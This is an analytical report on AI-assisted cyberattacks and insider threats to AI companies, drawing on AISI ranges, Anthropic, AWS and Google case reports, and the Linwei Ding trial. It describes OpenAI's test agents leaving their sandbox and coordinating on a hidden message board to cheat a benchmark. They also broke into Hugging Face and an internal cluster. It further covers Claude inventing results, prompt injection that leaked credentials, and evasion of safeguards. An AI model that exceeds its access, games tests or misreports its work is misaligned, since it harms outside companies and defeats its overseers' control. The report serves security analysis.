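During an attack, a good security team may cut off a machine, change passwords or take a server offline, so that some of what the agent learned earlier is no longer true. In AISI's published ranges, the network stays much the same unless the agent changes it. An agent that adapts to unexpected obstacles, as the Astra models did, might also adapt to a defender, but a defender, unlike a faulty tool, can deliberately mislead it. AISI says it will test models in ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

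An agent in a range also has no reason to avoid detection and can try every route, because AISI does not subtract points for noise. If it had to stay hidden, it would need to work more slowly and give up some promising routes, so its success rate would probably fall. But AISI did not tell the models to be stealthy, so their noisy behaviour in the ranges is not evidence that they can't be. Irregular found that Astra succeeds about half the time on separate evasion tasks, which suggests that it has some ability to avoid detection, although it might have to do so many times in a long intrusion.

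Unfamiliar systems are another difficulty for models, which have probably been trained on much more text about ordinary Windows networks than about the software a particular AI developer has written to run its computing clusters. One experiment on a real system suggests that this unfamiliarity may not protect a developer for long. For less than £150 in tokens, a frontier model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data and computing jobs. AISI reports that its engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

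For an AI developer, this small experiment may be more worrying than the larger ranges. The attack started from an ordinary user's account, which a placed worker would have, and did not need the victim to click on anything or reply to a message. Many researchers at a developer run their jobs on shared computers. If a similar route existed there, even a worker with no role in handling model weights might reach the files of someone who does handle them. However, the experiment covered only one system and one misconfiguration, and finding a route does not show that a theft could be completed unnoticed.

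AISI also had the models' cyber safeguards disabled for the Zero Energy tests, because it wanted to measure what the models were capable of rather than which requests they would refuse. OpenAI trains its public models to refuse harmful requests, and it also uses classifiers that watch for abuse and later checks that find and disrupt misuse. Refusals hindered people in RAND's trial of hacking challenges. An attacker could split an intrusion into requests that each look like legitimate security work, but a typical Zero Energy run lasted 15 hours, which would give the developer many chances to notice.

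AISI tested the models' autonomy and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, so its results are only indirect evidence of uplift. A skilled person guiding the agent would probably do better than the agent alone. A novice might add very little, but the models in Zero Energy received only the objective, which a novice could also supply. However, he would lack a version of the model that agrees to help.

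The gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best closed models has narrowed, according to AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Help Net Security quotes Haigh as putting the gap at four to six months, and he expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. An attacker could run such a model on his own computers, where no company could see his requests or close his account.

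## Real intrusions in which AI did most of the work

Before people let AI agents hack for them, they asked language models questions and then carried out the attacks themselves. Microsoft, working with OpenAI, saw a North Korean group it calls Emerald Sleet use models this way to research publicly reported software flaws. According to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers in the last quarter of 2025 were using AI to work faster at scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware.

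Between August 2025 and November 2026, security companies and AI developers described several groups that had used AI agents to carry out attacks on real organisations. The groups differed greatly in skill, and people nearly always made some of the decisions.

### One criminal and at least 17 organisations

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal it labels GTG-2002 had used Claude Code to steal data and then demand money for keeping it private. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

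Claude searched thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped the criminal move through victims' networks, and sorted the stolen files. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal had given it written instructions on preferred methods, but Anthropic says Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take.

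The stolen data included medical records, bank details, government credentials and documents under arms-export controls. Anthropic puts the ransom demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in one place but says in another that some exceeded $500,000. It does not say whether anyone paid.

Three months later, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in this case, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier emphasis on Claude's strategic decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the criminal supervised closely while Claude entered most of the commands. The attack would then be a borderline case of autonomous intrusion.

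### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which people did much less of the work. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, which targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

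The group built software that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. An operator entered a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, found flaws and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected credentials and tested where each one worked. The operators approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to get further into the systems, and the choice of data to take. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later study by Anthropic researchers, adds that a person directed the final download.

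Anthropic does not name the victims. It says the attackers took user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data, and searched one technology company's databases for proprietary information. Guru and colleagues say Claude had prepared tens of thousands of proprietary records for removal.

Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams, which stayed in the victims' networks after the first operation had met its goals. Claude's detailed notes made it easier for a new operator to take over. There is very little evidence of such handoffs in the North Korean worker cases, where access came from a job and not from a break-in as it did here.

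Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude's false claims also make intrusions harder to verify. Anthropic's investigators can see Claude's reports of success during an attack, but they need evidence from the victim to tell which are true. Anthropic says it validated the handful of intrusions but doesn't explain how. This is a reason for caution about any victim count that an AI company makes from its own logs.

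### What "80–90%" measures

Anthropic's best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but it defines the work differently in different places. It gives the figure as a share of "tactical operations" in its summary and of "all tactical work" later. It also estimates that humans contributed 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of activity, the volume of requests and patterns of use, so the figure seems closest to a count of operations, though Anthropic gives no formula.

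It would be easy to conclude that AI had multiplied the group's output by five or ten. That conclusion needs a share of labour time. If AI took over a share *s* of the time people spend on an attack, and did its part instantly, the same people could carry out at most this many times as many attacks:

1 / (1 − *s*)

The limit is 5 if *s* is 80 per cent and 10 if it is 90 per cent. Checking the AI's claims would lower the limit, from 10 to 5 if the checks took another tenth of the original labour.

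The share of operations that AI performs does not measure this limit, because some operations take far longer than others. Suppose an attack consists of 900 automatic checks that take a second each and 100 decisions that take a person five minutes each. A machine that does all the checks performs 90 per cent of the operations but saves only 15 minutes out of more than eight and a half hours, so the attackers' output would rise by about 3 per cent.

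Anthropic gives times for two parts of the campaign. Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. Claude then worked on a database for 2 to 6 hours, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. People accounted for about 1 to 14 per cent of the combined time. But nobody knows how long a skilled person would have needed to do Claude's part, and ordinary scanning software could have done some of it. The figures also leave out the time the group spent building its system.

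The claim also covers only "tactical" work, which excludes deciding whom to spy on and why, and what to do with the stolen information. A campaign could be 90 per cent automated in Anthropic's sense and still depend completely on a few people's judgement.

### The case for doubt

Outsiders can check very little of the November 2025 report. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish internet addresses or file signatures that other companies could use to search their own networks for the same attackers. MITRE, an American non-profit, now lists the campaign in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The entry is not independent confirmation, because it closely follows Anthropic's account.

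The methods were also familiar. Anthropic says that GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on openly available security-testing tools, and that the group's own programming mainly connected those tools to Claude. Security testers automated scanning and password checks long before language models existed, so a sceptic could describe Claude as a new way to run old programs. The group succeeded against a few of its 30 targets. A skilled team might have done at least as well without AI, and Anthropic offers no such comparison.

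Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. Its account is embarrassing because the attackers deceived Claude and got past its safeguards for a time, but it also advertises Claude's abilities and ends by recommending AI to defenders. Anthropic therefore plausibly had motives both to understate and to exaggerate what happened. Only Anthropic has the full records, so nobody else can tell whether either motive affected its wording.

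In March 2026, Microsoft had still not seen attackers use AI agents on a large scale, although it watches many groups. It found that most malicious use of AI produced text, code or media, while people controlled the objectives and targets. Once inside a network, attackers mainly used AI to understand what they had found and decide where to go next. Of the groups Microsoft described, Coral Sleet, a North Korean group, used agents most extensively. It used them to prepare for attacks by creating fake company websites, setting up servers and testing malware.

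Microsoft's finding and Anthropic's can both be true, because a few autonomous campaigns could take place without the practice being widespread. Anthropic's main claim is that AI did most of the work, which is compatible with the use of familiar methods. Many organisations remain vulnerable to old methods, so an attacker who can apply them to 30 targets at once has gained something even if no step is new.

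The missing evidence is harder to excuse. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but the public cannot verify this. Even a full list of addresses and file signatures would show only that an attack had happened. An investigator would need the AI company's logs or the attackers' own files to learn how much of the attack AI carried out.

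### Evidence from attackers' servers

Amazon's investigators obtained AI-written attack plans, victims' configurations and program code that an attacker had left on a publicly accessible server. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, or about 15 a day. Some organisations owned several of the firewalls, so there were fewer victims than devices.

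The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write programs and plan each stage, then ran the programs and followed the plans, so AI did less than in GTG-1002's campaign. The attacker entered through weak passwords on exposed equipment, took complete databases of credentials from several organisations and tried to reach their backups. Attackers often do this before deploying ransomware, but AWS does not report any. AWS recommends some of its own security services in the same post, so it too has a commercial interest, but its evidence came from the attacker's server, not from records of its own customers' conversations with an AI system.

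Google's evidence shows attackers delegating more of their work to AI during 2026. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker that used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents looked for weaknesses and checked them with little human oversight, but Google doesn't report that they broke in. In another case, criminals planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw. Google has high confidence that they used AI to find the flaw and write code to exploit it, partly because the code contained tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score. Google may have stopped them before they could use the code.

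A theft in the second quarter of 2026 went further. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal other organisations' credentials. AI agents planned, built and ran the campaign from a prompt and a set of written instructions, dealt with technical faults as they came up, and took thousands of credentials in less than six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* credits the agents with the original break-in too, but Help Net Security credits them only with what followed.

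Google evidently did not regard this campaign as fully autonomous, since it said when it published the case in September that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Ten weeks later, it announced that it had for the first time seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws, without human involvement. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that Google found the system on an exposed server. The system studied software updates to learn which flaws they fixed, wrote code to exploit those flaws and launched the attacks itself.

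*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* attributes the link to Russian speakers to comments written in Russian, which are modest evidence of who the attackers were. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but none of these accounts names a victim or describes a loss. Google's announcement is therefore better evidence that attackers have built and used such a system than that it does much damage.

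John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, accepts part of the sceptics' argument. In Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, he says that attackers are exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale, but not necessarily with new methods.

In one case, no attacker directed the AI. OpenAI said that in July 2026 its experimental agents left their testing environment and entered parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. OpenAI had no reason to want this intrusion, so there is less cause to suspect that someone exaggerated the agents' role to sell a product.

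### Four cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable ones and says they are not typical. They differ in how much the operators left to Claude:

| Group | Who acted | What AI did | What people kept | What victims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
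| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | Scouted targets, helped exploit a previously unknown flaw, reviewed code and checked findings | The political aim and the publication of stolen data | 12 to 26 GB of data, including party donor and member records and a mailbox of 15,000 messages |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Looked for flaws around the clock, scouted foreign governments and explored networks after a break-in | Development and hands-on intrusions against Chinese organisations | Students' personal data and a Southeast Asian government agency's citizen records |
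| GTG-20006 | Operators whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage | Ran deceptive email campaigns, rebuilt malware that security products had detected, and sorted stolen data | Each decision about whom to target | Mail from at least eight organisations, over 300,000 identity records and a drone maker's software |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Tested stolen credentials, explored unfamiliar systems and copied data | General goals, extortion and sales | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, and data from about 200 customers of another company |

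GTG-50029, an activist, is the best example of how much one person can do with AI. The activist targeted 42 organisations, mainly European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers, and gained internal access to at least 14. For a month, the activist used stolen AI keys to run the campaign. With Claude's help, the activist also combined the new data with tens of millions of records from older leaks and published the result on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement.

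GTG-50014's operators were sometimes even less involved. After one affiliate broke into a software company, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting data about its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate obtained more than 2,100 sets of login tokens (small files that keep a user signed in) from over 40 organisations. Anthropic says the operators often gave Claude a general goal and may not have understood the systems it was searching.

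GTG-10007 used Claude both to attack organisations and to prepare future attacks. The group targeted about 50 organisations, and one of its automated processes found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Some of these may not be real, since Claude had often overstated its findings for GTG-1002. However, the group had confirmed in its own laboratory several flaws in another security product.

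Anthropic saw a more cautious division of labour in the GTG-20006 case. A person chose each target, while Claude ran commands inside victims' networks and took the data out. But some scheduled tasks kept access to stolen accounts and copied files from them without human involvement. If a security product detected the group's malware, agents changed and retested it until the product no longer detected it. Defenders had long relied on detection to slow attackers down, and automation makes that delay much shorter.

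Anthropic cautions that humans still make the decisions that matter most to them, especially choosing targets, reviewing results and turning what they steal into money. It also says that a person directed every step of several of the most serious breaches, though it does not say which ones. A highly automated attack therefore isn't necessarily more damaging, and a defender who looks only for autonomous agents could miss the worst attacks.

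Anthropic also addressed some of the criticism of its earlier report. For most of the hacking cases, it published technical traces that other companies can look for. It also noted that in July 2026 Microsoft had already described the method GTG-20006 used to reach hotel guests. Microsoft's description supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but not its account of Claude's role. The victims' identities and the full logs remain private, so outsiders still cannot check how much the agents did by themselves.

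### How most banned attackers used Claude

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 observed actions to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample probably over-represents people who used Claude heavily or carelessly.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. Sixty-nine per cent used it to develop attack capabilities, usually malware, and 84 per cent used it to help avoid detection. Only 54 of them (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, or going from one machine to another inside a victim's network, which an agent needs to do in almost any long intrusion. This fits what Microsoft found in March 2026 and suggests that GTG-1002 was unusual even among the attackers Anthropic caught.

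Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Over the same period, attackers shifted from malware development towards tasks that usually follow a break-in, such as listing the user accounts on a network.

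GTG-1002 scored 100, the maximum, but used only 30 different techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. Unlike those accounts, GTG-1002 had Claude link the techniques and choose the next step. MITRE ATT&CK had no category for this because MITRE designed the catalogue to describe individual actions. A security team that counts techniques could therefore rate an autonomous intrusion as fairly ordinary.

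### How skilled were the attackers?

Several examples in Anthropic's September report are poor evidence for its section heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". GTG-20006's operators behaved like professional spies. One of the students in GTG-10007 had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. An attacker in the GTG-50014 cases claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies, which would be unusual for a beginner. In the earlier cases, GTG-1002 was a well-resourced state group that could build its own attack system, and the criminal behind GTG-2002 already had preferred methods to give Claude.

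These people may still have gained a great deal from AI. Two students would once have needed many colleagues to watch 50 organisations and search for new flaws day and night. But this is uplift in how much work trained people can do, and it doesn't show that an untrained person could do the same work.

GTG-50029 could be better evidence, since Anthropic presents it as a case of AI turning a low-level activist into an advanced attacker. The results are impressive for one person, but Anthropic says nothing about the activist's education or earlier work, and a skilled programmer with political motives would leave similar traces.

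Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score among the 832 accounts. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. They conclude that skill is a poor guide to how much AI helps an attacker. But Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades would weaken the correlation even if skill mattered a lot. The score also measures how dangerous the activity was with AI, without comparing it to what the person could have done alone.

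Amazon's case is the clearest test because AWS could read the attacker's own notes about what went wrong. AWS rates the attacker, a person or small group, as having low to medium skill. With AI, the attacker produced a collection of programs that would normally suggest a well-resourced team, but "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest routes. When a target had installed its updates or closed the connection that a plan relied on, the attacker could not adapt the plan or repair the code, and moved on to an easier victim.

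On this evidence, AI lets a weakly skilled attacker break into many badly protected organisations, but helps much less against a particular well-protected one. That limit would matter much more to someone who wants one AI developer's model weights, and so can't move on to an easier target, than to a criminal who will accept any victim.

AI agents may already need less human help. In January and February 2026, Amazon's attacker depended on a person to notice failures and fix them. By December, the best models were repairing their own tools in the AI Security Institute's hardest range. None of Anthropic's September hacking cases involved its most capable models, so documented intrusions lag behind what agents can do in tests. A newer agent might fail less often in a repeat of the January and February campaign, but no investigator has yet published such a case.

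No attacker in these cases was a placed worker. In one intrusion, GTG-50014's affiliates started with a single developer's stolen access token and gained full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An employer may give a similar token to a placed worker in a programming job. How much he could do with it would depend on how much access the employer allowed, and Anthropic does not say how much access the stolen token had.

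## Attacks and insider cases at AI companies

None of the best-documented attacks on AI companies combines a worker planted inside the company with an AI agent. In 2026, a criminal stole API keys from an AI vendor, used AI agents to attack about thirty AI companies, and tried and failed to access an unreleased Claude model. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had ordered an attack. The best-known insider, a former Google engineer, was skilled and worked under his own name.

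The term "AI company" covers several kinds of business. Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable models and hold their weights. Other companies host, test or resell those models, or build products on them. These companies seldom hold the weights, but they do hold access keys to the models, and some can use a model before its public release.

### Thirty AI companies in four days

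GTG-50020 is a financially motivated, Russian-speaking attacker who used to break into hotel-booking and financial technology companies. The attacker took about 26 GB of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. Anthropic describes in its September 2026 report how the attacker then used similar methods against the AI industry.

The first victim in the AI industry was a vendor with an automated system for running evaluations. The attacker fed the system malicious instructions, and it revealed the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys to models from several AI developers. The attacker immediately used these keys to continue attacking the vendor and unrelated targets.

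A second campaign from the same servers attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The attacker had found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes for each company. Some agents looked for flaws in the companies' web applications and tried to exploit them without supervision. In another part of the operation, a person set the scope for each target. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the companies the attacker got into.

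The attacker's stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model. More than a dozen routes to it failed, and Anthropic says the attacker never got into the company's own systems. Anthropic does not explain why the attacker wanted the model, which might have helped with later attacks or sold for a high price. If a route had worked, the attacker could have used the model but not copied its weights, so Anthropic could have ended the access once it noticed.

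Like the attacker in Amazon's firewall case, a thief who wants API keys can move on to an easier victim, but one who wants a particular model has to get past the laboratory that made it or an outsider the laboratory trusts with it. According to Anthropic, other groups have also tried to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes, which give approved outsiders access the public doesn't have. A laboratory that lets outsiders test a model before release therefore depends on their security as well as its own.

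Anthropic's account is the only detailed one. As in its earlier cases, the company would have known little about what happened inside the victims' systems. It also had an obvious interest in reporting that its unreleased model had stayed out of reach, though saying so despite doubts would have been a considerable risk.

GTG-50020 also lured people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over the verified sessions. Anthropic describes this as a way to get into financial and other accounts, not to get jobs. But an employer that checks a new worker's identity online faces the same problem, because a genuine person may pass the check and someone else may use the account afterwards.

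### What a stolen API key is worth

According to Anthropic, attackers want API keys so they can sell them, run their own work at the owner's expense, and make that work look like the owner's.

Some criminal groups now steal only access to AI. They sell it through brokers, often to unauthorised resellers who use each access key until it stops working and then replace it. Many of the keys come from customers who accidentally published them in code, mobile apps or websites, so the thief may not have to break into anything.

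People who buy cheap access to AI models are sometimes victims too. GTG-50021, a group that speaks Russian and Ukrainian, offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. A similar scheme collected every credential on the victim's computer and kept collecting new ones after the victim reset them. An engineer at an AI company who installed such a program to save a little money could expose every other credential on their computer along with their AI account.

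The computing power is probably worth less to an attacker than the other two benefits. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network, a typical successful run cost $168. Thirty such runs would cost about $5,000, which is little to someone who hopes to extort more than a million. An operation whose agents work continuously for months would cost far more, but even then the attacker might care most about leaving no payment records.

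Stolen keys can hide an attacker for weeks. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain during that time. GTG-50029, the activist, relied on stolen keys for a month and mixed the requests with the owners' ordinary traffic. An AI developer that notices such an attack sees it coming from a legitimate customer's account. If the developer blocks the key, the attacker can switch to another, perhaps from a different developer.

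Stolen keys also distort the evidence about who misuses AI. Studies of banned accounts, such as Anthropic researchers' study of 832 hackers' accounts, will miss attackers whose activity looked like a paying customer's. Careful attackers have the most reason to work this way, so the studies probably include too few of them.

A placed worker might not need to steal a key, because companies that build products on AI models often have to give their programmers access to those models. A worker who receives a key can copy it quickly, without understanding the company's network or keeping the job for long. In the cases Anthropic describes, however, the keys came from break-ins, malware and careless publication, not from fraudulent employees.

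### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. To measure the most the models could do, it had reduced their usual refusals. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers.

Greenblatt (2026), whose organisation Redwood Research investigated the incident with METR, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also used credentials exposed on the internet to enter four accounts on four other services, and that agents in other evaluations had entered a few more.

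OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using the internet and a message board without permission |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 10 July | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
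| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's internal network and take full control of a research cluster |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without naming OpenAI |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform but only a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published before it finished investigating, also describes a small loss: some internal datasets and several credentials. At that point, Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

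The agents evidently had much more access than they used. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, says in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. An extortionist with the same access would probably have taken as much as possible.

The agents attacked only to pass problems in the ExploitGym test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these problems, which made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they reasoned that the test would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face to get round this check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not contain it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

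Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One paused because its task did not cover attacks on an outside company, but resumed after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Anyone relying on agents' caution to prevent an attack would therefore have to consider what the agents might tell one another.

### Why shared discoveries matter

The message board let agents build on one another's discoveries. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an attack requires three separate flaws, and that each agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding any one of them. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of finding all three. If 700 agents work without communicating, the chance that any of them finds all three is only about 0.07 per cent. If they share what they find, the group needs just one agent to find each flaw, and its chance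 is:

(1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰)³ ≈ 99.7%

The real advantage must be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to miss the same things. Still, a test of a single agent may be a poor measure of what hundreds can do together. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the AI Security Institute's hardest network, but Sol agents at Hugging Face reproduced an exploit and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

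### What the attack means for insiders and criminals

The incident on OpenAI's own network is the closest comparison to a placed worker. The agents started with limited access, much as a junior employee would, and gained administrator rights over a research cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products. A placed worker who ran an agent from his work laptop would start from a roughly similar position, but he would have to avoid attention, whereas the agents worked where OpenAI expected strange behaviour.

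The agents caused an outage two weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access, on 26 May, and the alert of 19 July. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May. A company may therefore detect an attacker's activity several times without recognising the attack, particularly if each team knows only part of it. Hugging Face, which had never seen the agents before, detected and stopped the intrusion within days, largely with its own AI tools.

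The attack shows that AI agents can break into a real AI company, but criminals did not carry it out. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since deactivated, and the agents that drove the attack used an exceptional amount of computing power. Criminals had access to neither, and a model they could buy would have had more safeguards. OpenAI expects many other models, including freely available ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, so criminals may not lack a suitable model for long.

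### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for several Silicon Valley companies and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where Google trains AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he stole files by uploading them to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, then copied them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google.

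Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the number of stolen files at more than 500, while an expanded indictment in 2025 put it at more than 1,000. Even the larger number comes to only about three files a day. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This information is part of the knowledge of how to train a model. The descriptions of the stolen files do not include model weights.

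While still at Google, Ding attended investor meetings for one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that during a visit to China he had an intern use his Google identity card so that he would seem to be at the office, much as a laptop farm makes a remote worker seem to be where the laptop is.

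A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions. They required proof that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, and the judge found too little evidence of this, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison.

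Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a Chinese venture firm that the department says gave Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

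Ding differed from the insider in the first claim about AI. He could do his job and had the right to be there, and AI has no role in the accounts of his theft. Identity checks or a harder technical interview would not have kept him out.

The theft required almost no technical skill, because Ding copied documents that his job already let him read. An unskilled worker with the same access could have copied them too. Getting onto a team that designs computing infrastructure and knowing which documents mattered would have been harder for that worker. An AI system could help with choosing the documents, as Claude did when it sorted stolen files for criminals.

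A placed worker would also have to avoid exposure long enough to copy the documents. Ding's uploads continued for 49 weeks, and he stayed at Google for another seven months. If a placed worker had a 5 per cent chance of exposure each week, he would have only an 8 per cent chance of lasting 49 weeks. With a weekly chance of 2 per cent, he would have a 37 per cent chance. But he might not need that long. If he were willing to lose the job, he could copy a thousand documents much faster than Ding did, at a greater risk of setting off an alarm.

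### Placed workers at AI companies

North Korean workers have applied to AI companies. Conant and Tilley's work at Okta showed that interviews of these workers at AI companies rose from mid-2023. They suggest that AI companies in a hurry to hire may check applicants less thoroughly, and warn that programmers often receive access to sensitive systems and data on their first day. If so, a worker caught within a month may still have had time to take something.

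The best evidence that one of these workers held a job at an AI company is still Recorded Future's recording of an operator who was logged in to his employer's accounts while interviewing for another job. Recorded Future did not name the employer, which could be a small chatbot company or a much larger one.

Neither Okta nor Recorded Future has publicly confirmed a placement at a frontier laboratory. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a laboratory might not notice a placed worker and would have little reason to announce one it found. Laboratories also advertise many remote software jobs of the kind these workers look for, though few jobs are close to the model weights.

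Workers may also reach AI companies through an agency. McKenzie (2026), in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, describes being invited into a North Korean cell's online workspaces. The cell found clients through an American staffing agency that offered specialists in AI automation and programming to technology start-ups. McKenzie has high confidence that the agency is a front and that its chief executive places workers under false identities. This is one independent researcher's conclusion, and no court has tested it.

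One of the cell's new recruits, whom McKenzie calls Jasmine, had no technical skills and had never attended an interview. The cell recruited her for her spoken English, to attend interviews and meetings as a "caller". Within days it had given her a false persona and put her in front of a client's chief executive. Colleagues who already worked for that client did the technical work.

Jasmine's case shows that an unskilled person can be useful in such a scheme without having to pass as a programmer for long. Her employers already had people who could program but lacked someone who could speak convincingly to clients. The case would support the first claim only if the cell had replaced its programmers with AI, but McKenzie describes skilled colleagues. Jasmine's arrival also caused the cell considerable trouble, so even a caller may need more experience than the cell expected.

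Agency workers can pose a risk to laboratories through other companies that have access to their models. Conant and Tilley point out that large outsourcing firms place staff with many clients at once, so one fraudulent hire may expose several businesses. GTG-50020 had to trick an AI vendor's system into releasing the keys to several developers' models. A worker placed at such a vendor might receive similar keys for his job, though the laboratories whose models he could then use would never have interviewed him.

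### Attacks on people who apply for AI jobs

North Korean operatives have also targeted genuine job applicants. CNN's *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms* (2025) describes a fake recruitment website that the security company Validin discovered in November 2025. The site imitated a well-known hiring service and advertised invented jobs at leading AI and cryptocurrency companies, including one for a product manager working on Claude. According to Validin, the operatives wanted lasting access to applicants' computers before the applicants joined a company.

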